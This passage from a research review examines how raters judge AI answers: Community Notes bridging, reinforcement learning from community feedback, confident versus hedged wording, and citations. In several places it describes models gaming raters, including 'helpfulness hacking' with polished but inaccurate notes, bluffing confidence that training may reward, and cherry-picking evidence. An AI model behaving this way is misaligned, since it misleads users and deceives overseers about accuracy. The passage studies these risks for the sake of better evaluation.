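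The fit minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on large terms. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each note term but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint, so the fit attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. In an invented example, ten people rate each of two notes as helpful (1), the mean rating across all notes is 0.5, and every rater is equally generous. For the first note, five raters have viewpoint +1 and five have −1. Giving this note a viewpoint would raise the prediction for one group and lower it for the other, so the note term has to account for the approval of both, and it comes to 0.49. For the second note, all ten raters have viewpoint +1, so the fit gives the note a viewpoint of 0.42 and a note term of only 0.08. X would display the first note but not the second.

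This removes only the shared bias that comes from viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that, after accounting for viewpoint, the standard model gives all raters equal influence on the note term. They propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings, corrected for ideology, follow the estimated quality of notes. On notes with many ratings, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. That accuracy cannot mean agreement with the facts, because they had no true quality scores for real notes. If most raters on both sides hold a misconception, the extra weight goes to those who share it, and a rheumatologist who keeps rejecting popular notes loses influence.

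### Is agreement across viewpoints evidence of truth?

Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *Rescuing Counterspeech* that approval from groups inclined to disagree about a claim can identify persuasive corrections. Suppose group A is inclined to believe a false claim and group B is inclined to doubt it. A reply that only A likes probably repeats the error, and one that only B likes won't persuade anyone in A. A reply that both groups like is probably a correction, because B likes it, and a persuasive one, because A does.

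The argument holds only if at least one group doubts the falsehood. Suppose each side approves 60% of true notes, while a false note has an 80% chance of approval from the side it favours and a 10% chance from the other. If the two sides judge independently, both approve 36% of true notes and 8% of false ones, so joint approval makes the odds of truth 4.5 times as high. Now suppose both sides believe the knuckle legend, and each approves 40% of true notes and 60% of false ones. Both then approve 16% of true notes and 36% of false ones, so joint approval cuts the odds of truth by more than half. Left and right do not disagree about knuckles, so requiring approval from both does not protect against the legend. Requiring approval from both doctors and everyone else would be more useful, because those groups would disagree about it.

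The survey evidence from Wojcik and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it measures whether notes persuade readers, not whether they are accurate. The team showed randomly chosen Twitter users a possibly misleading post with or without its note. In the April 2022 survey, those who saw notes favoured by the model were about 26% less likely to agree with the post. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41% for the model's notes and 22% for notes chosen by a large majority of plain votes, but the team used that survey to choose its model, which tends to inflate the chosen model's result. Wojcik and colleagues call a note informative if it changes readers' agreement with the post, so a false note that talked readers out of a true claim would also count as informative.

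More direct evidence is encouraging for the subjects it covers. Allen and colleagues (2024) examined notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. We can't credit bridging for this without also knowing how accurate the notes that failed to win agreement were. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 19,042 posts that the chatbot Grok had rated for accuracy. X displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts rated inaccurate and on 1.6% of those rated accurate, so the system distinguishes between them to a fair degree if Grok's ratings are sound. Of the notes on posts rated accurate, 37.4% were legitimate because they added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

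The 7.0% also means that most inaccurate posts had no note displayed. A lack of agreement is therefore poor evidence that a note is false. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that notes on divisive political topics rarely reach consensus, even where the facts are clear. If developers used notes that failed to reach consensus as rejected answers, a reward model could learn to give accurate statements lower scores because they are controversial.

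### Training a model on bridged ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these ratings to train language models through *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model would predict how various kinds of raters would rate a new note. The system would then compute the note term from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, a note couldn't get a high reward by pleasing only the largest group.

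An inaccurate note can still earn a high rating by sounding neutral and well researched. Li and colleagues warn that a model may learn to write such polished notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They also expect a model that maximises the predicted score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding some variety. Neither the bridging formula nor the variety bonus checks the facts, so the proposal relies on raters to notice errors.

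The ratings that Li and Bakker collected give some reason for concern. Raters who criticised a note were less likely to complain of bias or poor sources when the model had written it than when a human had. They marked the notes as incorrect about equally often, in 24.0% of critical ratings for the model and 22.6% for humans, a difference that chance could explain. The model's advantage was more than tone, since its notes attracted fewer critical ratings overall and cited outlets with better records for accuracy. But raters noticed sourcing and neutral language most, and a reward model would learn to reward these.

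X has since put a related system into use, an automatic writer described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). It uses two language models, one of them a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful enough to display. It also chooses posts where a note is likely to succeed, filters its drafts with a model that predicts helpfulness, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, so its success can't be credited to training alone. Miller and colleagues judge the writer by ratings, views and speed. Ratings also guided its training and filters, so high ratings could reflect better notes, better knowledge of what raters like, or both.

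Raters can also give their reasons. Since February 2026, X has let them suggest changes to notes drafted by Grok, which then revises the text. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim improved helpfulness the most. The revised notes were still shown less often than notes written by humans or models alone, partly because too few people rated them. Helpfulness scores can't show whether the corrections were right, but unlike an upvote, a suggestion that names an error gives developers a specific claim to check.

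Methods called "reinforcement learning from community feedback" no longer always use bridging. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name for training on pairs of research papers in which the preferred paper has more citations. Citation counts, like upvotes, depend on how many people came across the work, and they don't require agreement between opposing groups.

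## How confident wording changes human judgements

An answer's wording can sway a rater who sees only two answers and no votes. Corrections for exposure and viewpoint don't account for this effect, because they adjust only for who saw an answer and who voted on it.

"Probably not, I think" and "No" both answer the knuckle question correctly, but they differ in *assertiveness*, or how confident an answer sounds regardless of its accuracy. Hedges lower assertiveness, and phrases such as "definitely" or "I'm certain" usually raise it. A plain "No" contains neither. Some phrases are hard to classify. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) lists "almost certain" as a hedge, though many readers would take it as a strong assurance.

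A model can also state its confidence as a number, such as "70% sure". Even if these numbers are well calibrated, the model's wording can mislead people. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it writes every answer as "The answer is X", readers who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time without warning.

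### What raters read before they choose

A reader can tell an answer's tone from its first line, but has to search the medical literature to check a claim about arthritis. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read the answers they compare by blurring the text on the screen, so that participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. The 300 participants each earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, and three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

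Participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer, but skipped more as they read on. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the answer they rejected and 15.6 of the one they chose. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, and to the rejected one in 25.4%. de Langis and colleagues suggest that people may be confirming the quality of their choice more than checking the alternative for faults.

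People who agreed had read no more of the text than people who disagreed. This could mean that skimming does little harm, or that people who skim agree because they relied on the same opening lines. Agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

de Langis and colleagues didn't vary the tone of the answers, so they can't show that raters used it in place of the parts they skipped. Revealing text with a mouse is also slower than normal reading. Still, their results suggest that nearly every rater will see an opening such as "I'm not sure, but", while many will miss a false claim or a source in the last sentence. Hurried raters are probably worse: *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons why raters may fall back on superficial features.

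### Errors that raters miss in assertive text

Hosking and colleagues tested how tone affects people who are looking for errors. In a preliminary experiment, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these ratings most. Factual errors also lowered them, but much less.

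The error-checkers also reported more factual errors when the researchers showed them a text that answered a different request, even though the mismatch couldn't make its statements false. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions on how to write. They used one instruction to make a model respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the subject very well, and another to make it cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. They used two more to get simple or complex language. Again, one group of crowdworkers rated quality and another marked errors, while a third rated how assertive and complex each of the 1,500 texts was.

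Changing a text's tone might also change how many errors it contains, so the researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error. The table compares their results with the crowdworkers', leaving out refusals. An inconsistency means that the text misrepresents something in the request, such as a news article it was supposed to summarise.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
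|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors in those texts at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half in the cautious texts. Their instructions were to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so either few of them did or the searches didn't help much.

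The experiment doesn't fully isolate tone. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, so crowdworkers had less to check. The researchers also knew the hypothesis and could see how each text sounded. With 300 examples across five settings, each setting had about 60, so the 24.6% represents roughly 14 texts and the 12.5% about six. Chance could explain that difference in actual errors, but it is less likely to explain why the crowdworkers fell 22.3 points short of the researchers on assertive texts and only 5.4 points short on cautious ones.

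### A correlation of 0.68

Assertiveness ratings and quality ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether raters like an answer because it sounds assertive or find it assertive because it is good. The wording of the question makes the second more likely, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and an answer with strong reasons is persuasive even if its tone is modest.

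The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause because the researchers chose them. The assertive instruction raised quality ratings slightly, while the cautious one produced the worst-rated texts. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters may have disliked the refusals more than the cautious tone. A confident tone isn't necessary for a high rating. At the same rated quality, answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than those from Meta's Llama 2.

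### Confident phrases, plain statements and hedges

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) repeats the common claim that comparisons between two answers tend to favour assertive ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this preference in four datasets used to train a reward model. They searched the chosen and rejected texts for confident phrases and hedges.

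The preference labels that Zhou and colleagues examined were biased against hedging, but they did not favour confident phrases either. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Raters also slightly disfavoured confident phrases, which appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. When texts were compared in pairs, hedged texts won 8% less often than texts with confident phrases and 9% less often than plain ones. Plain texts also won 9% more often than texts with confident phrases.

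The bias is also small. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the percentages imply that raters chose texts with a hedge about 47% of the time and texts with a confident phrase about 48% of the time. The comparison doesn't hold content fixed, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse. One of the four datasets, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, may not record human choices, since its name suggests that its labels are synthetic.

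Zhou and colleagues also measured how people act on such phrases. They showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities with only the opening of an imaginary assistant's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. The researchers then gave the same kinds of openings to the reward model.

| Opening | People who would rely on it | Average reward score |
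|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's...") | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Confident ("I'm certain it's...") | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedged ("I think it's...") | 9.5% | −1.86 |

In Zhou and colleagues' study, people relied on plain statements almost as much as on confident phrases, which helps reconcile its findings with those of Hosking and colleagues. Hosking and colleagues measured how assertive a whole text sounded, and a text can sound assertive without words like "certainly". Zhou and colleagues counted particular phrases, and over 90% of the texts in their datasets contained no hedge. Raters could easily favour an assertive tone and still find "I'm 100% certain" a little off-putting.

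Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward scores give a plain opening a 99.7% chance of beating a hedged one, whereas the labels show only a small disadvantage for hedges. The scores can't establish that the reward model greatly amplified the raters' bias, because it had learned from complete texts and was scoring fragments that didn't name any city. Later tests of reward models address this question more directly.

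### Misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt

In three further experiments, groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with Marvin and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When Marvin used confident wording only for correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

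In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 rounds. Participants did worse in those rounds, making 76% of decisions correctly, and reached only 86% in the remaining 30 rounds, although Marvin's wording was by then reliable. For another group, Marvin hedged five correct answers in the first 20 rounds. Their score started lower, at 66%, but rose to 98% once the wording became reliable.

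Participants recovered from misplaced doubt but not fully from misplaced confidence. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the 20% of participants who performed worst, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Participants received feedback after every round, but preference raters usually get none, so a rater who has learned to trust a confident tone would have little chance to find out that it is no longer reliable.

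### Tests that keep the content fixed

Both studies used models from 2023, and much better ones have since replaced them. Using newer models would change the number of errors in the texts more than how people react to a phrase, but those reactions may also have changed as people became used to chatbots.

A newer experiment also avoids the main weakness of the Hosking study by changing the wording without rewriting the content. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a description of a social situation, a model's moral verdict on it, and the model's explanation. Some explanations omitted a necessary step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The team randomly gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone by swapping words such as "might" for "likely" or "definitely".

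The confident tone reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%. If half of readers had reported an error in the neutral version, about 38% would report one in the confident version. But confident wording didn't noticeably change how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so it made them less critical without making the answer more appealing. This fits both the missed errors in Hosking and colleagues' study and the lack of a preference for confident phrases in Zhou and colleagues' study.

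The estimate covers both sound and flawed explanations, and 15.5% of readers reported errors in sound ones, so part of the effect may be fewer false alarms. Park and colleagues also chose moral questions because they are hard to check. Raters who can look up a fact, such as a date, may be less susceptible to confident wording. The study's explanations also came from GPT-4V, an older model.

Stated confidence affects beliefs as well. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, shown with a percentage or verbal label indicating confidence. Answers labelled high-confidence averaged 3.77, and those labelled low-confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the confidence indicator influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right.

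Hedges can make people trust an answer less, but they can also help people avoid mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedged descriptions made an AI system seem 27.3 points less confident and made people 20.7 percentage points less likely to accept its wrong moves, though the second result was barely statistically significant. A "self-hedged" version seemed about as unconfident, but people accepted its wrong moves 13.8 percentage points more often than the hedged version's, so sounding doubtful was not enough to make people careful about the moves that were wrong.

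*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result from Kim and colleagues (2024). When a model hedged in the first person, people answered more questions correctly but trusted the model's answers less and were less inclined to act on them. A preference label could easily reflect the lower trust but not the improved accuracy, because the rater chooses an answer before anyone sees what it leads people to do.

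These newer experiments show how wording affects error reports, beliefs and actions, which may not match what people choose when they compare two answers side by side. None of them repeats Zhou and colleagues' count of phrases in preference data.

### When tone is a sensible guide

Suppose confident answers are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 60%, and a rater can't check either. The rater will pick a correct answer 80% of the time by always choosing the confident one, and 70% of the time by tossing a coin. If exactly one of the two answers is right, and their errors are otherwise independent, the confident one is right about 73% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the confident answer and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the hedged one, and 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73).

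Raters may reasonably prefer confident answers when those answers are more often right, but training on these preferences can make confidence useless as a sign of accuracy. Suppose confident answers are right 80% of the time, hedged answers are right 60% of the time, and half of all answers are hedged. If training makes half of the hedged answers sound confident without making them more accurate, confident answers are then right only 73% of the time, and their lead over hedged ones falls from 20 points to 13. Once every answer sounds confident, 70% of them are right and raters can no longer use tone to judge accuracy. People who still expect 80% will trust the answers too much, even though each rater's original choice was sound.

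Zhou and colleagues gave nine models 284 multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express certainty or explain the reasoning. Answers with confident phrases were correct 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A rater who favoured the confident answers would have done better than one who ignored tone, even though nearly half of those answers were wrong.

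This may not extend far to other models and questions. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) concludes that the phrases models use to express confidence are unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models hedged little and stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. If nearly every answer comes with a stated confidence of 94%, that number doesn't help a rater choose between two answers.

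Hedges can become uninformative too. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes hesitancy that reflects real doubt from hesitancy that is merely performed, and found about twice as much performed hesitancy in text from language models as in text from human experts or non-experts. If a model adds "it may be worth considering" to true and false claims alike, a rater can ignore the phrase without losing any information.

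Raters also often compare two answers from the same model. If one answer is "No" and the other is "Probably not", both make the same claim, and choosing "No" can't reduce accuracy. The label still trains the reward model to prefer the confident version. Many such harmless choices could add up to a strong preference for confidence, even if each rater would have chosen a true hedged answer over a false confident one.

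One remedy is to ask labellers directly whether an answer's confidence is justified. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a labelling prompt for judging whether confidence matches correctness. Under this prompt, an answer without hedges counts as confident, much as it did for Zhou and colleagues' participants. But only someone who knows the right answer can apply this standard. Scoring rules for stated probabilities also require the right answers.

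### Do raters reward bluffing?

DeVilling's essay goes much further, arguing that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so training rewards a model for speaking as if it knows. DeVilling compares the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The essay also argues that in this kind of training "truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer would not raise its reward.

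Factual errors lowered quality ratings in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, although by less than they should have. If raters penalise even some errors, a reward model can learn to favour truth to some degree. In Zhou and colleagues' datasets, hedged texts lost only slightly more often than they won, so raters did not consistently penalise doubt.

Human raters may like some kinds of uncertainty. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) looked for features of answers that affect whether they win comparisons. Answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility or "embracing uncertainty" did better with three LLM judges but worse with humans. This is weak evidence about hedges, because the feature mixes several things and embracing uncertainty in life is different from doubting a fact. But it does suggest that LLM judges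 can favour certainty even where people don't.

If raters miss errors in assertive text and slightly disfavour hedges, they may choose a confident false answer over an honest hedged one without meaning to reward bluffing. DeVilling says that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate hedged one, but the essay contains no new data, and the source it cites for this claim is a 2020 paper about training models to write summaries.

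To test whether confident wording changes people's judgements, researchers could write true and false answers to the same questions, each in confident, plain and hedged versions of similar length, and ask people to choose between them. The most informative pairs would match a confident false answer with a hedged true one. If raters chose the false answer more than half the time, they would be rewarding bluffs. If they switched to the true answer when given the facts beforehand, the cause would be the effort of checking rather than a preference for bluffs.

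## How citations change human and machine judgements

Raters who can't easily check an answer may judge it by its tone. A citation should make checking easier by telling the rater where to look, though this depends on how the rater uses it.

A citation can be a *means of checking* an answer. A rater who opens deWeber and colleagues' paper can see that it supports the well-sourced knuckle answer. A citation can also be a *sign of quality*. Without opening it, a rater may reason that answers with references are usually more careful, which is sensible if such answers are in fact more careful. Or a citation can be *decoration*, which makes an answer look scholarly without making it more likely to be right. The reference in the mis-sourced knuckle answer is decoration because the paper is about the cracking sound.

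To tell these uses apart, researchers could replace a correct reference with an irrelevant one and leave the rest of the answer alone. Only raters who check references would change their choice. For the other raters, researchers could then test whether answers with references are more accurate than answers without them, which would show whether the presence of citations is a useful sign of quality.

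### Showing raters the evidence

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to help raters check answers. It was a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web through a text-only browser, save passages as it browsed, and cite them in its answers. Raters saw these passages when they compared two answers, so they could judge whether the passages supported a claim without researching the subject from scratch. Their choices became preference labels for a reward model.

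Raters preferred the best model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed the model's references for this comparison, so seeing references can't explain the raters' preference.

Nakano and colleagues warned that their method gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick. Raters see the passages the model selected but not the ones it left out, so training rewards it for choosing passages that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The researchers saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept assumptions built into a question. If someone asked such a model *why* knuckle cracking causes arthritis, it might look for and find pages that claim to explain how.

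*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer. The system ensured that the quotation appeared in the source. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Answers passed both tests for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that called for longer explanations. When the model could decline the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

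A real quotation can still come from an unreliable source. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited the company's own advertising as evidence. Menick and colleagues concluded that citing evidence is only one part of making a model trustworthy, because not every claim supported by evidence is true.

In both projects, developers showed raters the evidence. Commercial search assistants usually give only a link. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check whether the citations in answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat supported the text. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

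The systems with more accurate citations tended to get lower ratings for usefulness and fluency. With only four systems, this could easily be a coincidence, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it happened because some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. This made their citations accurate but their answers less readable and less relevant to the question. Raters may therefore have disliked the copying rather than the accurate citations, but a reward model trained on their ratings would still learn to prefer answers with weaker support. These systems date from early 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

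### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant links from a web search based on the answer, while others saw random, irrelevant links taken from earlier participants' questions.

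Answers without citations received an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for those with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. Chance could easily explain the difference between one citation and five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by only 0.13 points, 0.27 less than valid ones.

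Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their data support this only weakly. The estimated effect is 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.11 judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, so the true effect could be zero. The real uncertainty is greater, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. This also affects the estimate for valid citations, but that effect is three times as large.

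Few participants used the citations to check anything. They had to move the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. An address also gives less information than the page itself. When someone had checked an answer's random citations this way, the average rating was 7.55, no better than for answers without citations. This suggests that a bad citation loses its benefit once someone looks at it, but people may also have checked the answers they already doubted.

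These checks can't explain the whole difference between random and valid citations. Even if all 193 had involved random citations, they would have lowered that group's average by only about 0.13 points, around half the gap. The rest may be due to chance differences between the groups, or to something participants noticed about the random links without triggering the check.

The experiment measured trust in one answer at a time, but raters who compare two answers may react differently. For example, five citations may seem no better than one until a rater sees both answers side by side.

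### Public votes and researchers' votes

Two websites have collected comparisons between answers with citations. On Search Arena, members of the public ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models that can search the web, and vote. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) analysed 12,652 of these votes. On SciArena, researchers compare answers about scientific literature. For the first round of voting, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*SciArena*, 2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave each an hour of training.

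Both teams added citations to the Bradley–Terry formula, just as style control adds length. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win. Miroyan and colleagues normalised the differences between answers, so a coefficient of 0.285 for supporting citations means that an answer with a typical-sized lead in them would beat an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the time.

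Miroyan and colleagues checked whether citations supported the claims in about 800 conversations. They downloaded the cited pages and used a Gemini model to split each answer into claims and classify each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the citations in 3,000 comparisons, then grouped the irrelevant and contradicting citations together.

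| | Miroyan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Members of the public | Researchers |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Combined with irrelevant |
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The public favoured irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, as we would expect if they noticed only that a citation was present. The researchers favoured supporting citations and disfavoured irrelevant ones, as we would expect if they were checking whether the citations supported the claims.

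Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used the Search Arena votes to further test whether voters treat citations as a sign of quality. If they do, they should prefer answers that cite better sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news outlets, Yang found no significant link between votes and the outlets' quality or political leaning. However, the models rarely cited low-quality outlets, so voters had few chances to show a preference. Miroyan and colleagues found a small link between votes and the kind of website cited. Answers that cited programming sites, blogs or social media were more likely to win, and answers that cited Wikipedia were more likely to lose. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad to help with a specific question, or are updated too slowly to cover recent events.

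### Why the public and the researchers differ

Some of the difference may come from how the teams measured citations. Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so their negative coefficient could come mainly from contradictions. In that case, researchers might tolerate irrelevant citations as much as the public does.

The two Search Arena coefficients are also less precise than they look. With about 800 conversations, each has a standard error of at least 0.07 by a rough calculation, so the test could have missed a moderate preference for supporting citations. Because the team normalised the counts, equal coefficients don't mean that one irrelevant citation is worth as much as one supporting citation. If answers typically differ by four supporting citations and two irrelevant ones, each irrelevant citation would be worth about twice as much as a supporting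 one.

Many of the citations classed as irrelevant were still partly relevant. Miroyan and colleagues found cases where the source covered a related subject, or where the claim went slightly beyond what the source said. Voters could overlook these more easily than a link to an unrelated page.

Errors by the model that classified the citations would tend to make the two coefficients more alike. But the errors would have to be almost random to hide a gap as large as the one on SciArena, and human experts validated some of the labels.

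Expertise could plausibly explain the rest. SciArena's citations show authors and years, so a researcher may recognise a paper and know, without opening it, that it doesn't support the claim. A rheumatologist might reject the mis-sourced knuckle answer this way, but most people could not.

However, the two sites differ in more than their raters. Both models in a SciArena comparison receive the same 30 passages from papers, and the site removes headings and bold type from their answers. A model that cites a passage wrongly has probably misunderstood it, and its answer may have other faults. Raters could reject the answer for those faults without noticing the citation error. On Search Arena, each model runs its own searches, and one that searches more widely may produce both a better answer and more irrelevant links.

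Knowing that raters had access to sources doesn't tell us whether they relied on expertise or checked the citations. SciArena's raters could look up the cited papers, but the votes don't show how many did. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study could see each citation's address by hovering over it, but they rarely did.

The type of question does less to explain why the number of citations had a weaker effect on SciArena than on Search Arena. On Search Arena, the number of citations mattered most when people asked for analysis and had no significant effect when they wanted practical instructions. Researchers on SciArena mostly asked about scientific concepts, the state of a field or its open problems, which are closer to analysis than to instructions. Question type alone would therefore predict a stronger effect on SciArena.

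Settling this would require showing experts and the public the same pairs of answers, with correct references in some copies and irrelevant ones in others. If only the experts changed their choices, expertise would be the cause. If neither group did, the researchers on SciArena were probably responding to other faults in the answers.

### More sources or more citations?

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and added 169 from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, which 31 annotators with PhD-level training had judged. They separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, which they measured with the Shannon index:

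variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer whose four citations all go to deWeber and colleagues has a variety of 0, while one that cites four different papers once each has a variety of 2. Citing each of those four papers twice doubles the number of citations to eight but leaves the variety at 2.

The analysis also accounted for each answer's length and how much of its content was missing from the other answer. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation.

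| Feature | Researchers, SciArena | Annotators, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |
| Length | No significant effect | +21.4 points |

Hou and colleagues found that people preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that the number of citations had a slightly positive effect on votes from the same site. The studies' different controls can explain this. Citing a new paper raises both the number of citations and the variety of sources, so the two effects partly cancel out. Citing the same paper again raises only the number. Because Hou and colleagues hold variety fixed, the effect they find for the number of citations mostly reflects these repeats.

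This also makes the conflict with Search Arena less stark. A web answer with more citations often draws on more pages, so the public's preference for citations may partly be a preference for varied sources. Miroyan and colleagues didn't separate the two preferences.

Varied sources can serve any of the three roles. Several independent studies are better evidence than one, but five websites that copied the knuckle legend from each other are no better than one. Those five copies score as high on the Shannon index as five independent studies.

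The effect of variety in SciArena was only just statistically significant, and ResearchQA is small. All of these results are correlations, so they don't show that adding a source would make an answer win. The penalty for mismatched citations is the clearest sign that people paid attention to references. A mismatch is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never uses. Raters can spot a mismatch without opening a source, but this doesn't show whether the correctly listed sources support the claims.

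### LLM judges without access to the sources

An LLM judge that sees only the two answers can't look up a citation to check a claim. It may have learned about a well-known paper in training, but otherwise it can only judge the reference by how it looks.

Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four open models: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork, which was trained specifically as a judge. On the SciArena comparisons, a lead in source variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with these judges, compared with 1.8 points with the human researchers. The effect of having more citations varied by model. It lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork and slightly with Llama, and had no significant effect with the other two. A policy could therefore learn quite different citation habits depending on which judge supplied its labels.

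None of the judges significantly penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. The estimates for Llama and Gemma were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in people. The judges could have found these mismatches by comparing the citation numbers in the text with those in the reference list, so lack of access to the sources doesn't explain why they missed them.

Hou and colleagues then altered the references in one answer from each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. They made four separate changes:

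- They replaced publication years with years in the future.
- They replaced them with random incorrect years in the past.
- They shuffled the words in each title.
- They swapped the web addresses between references, so that the links no longer matched the titles.

Each of the first three changes made every judge less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the link addresses lowered preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for two judges. Yet this change would do the most harm to a reader who wanted to check the answer, because the links would open the wrong pages.

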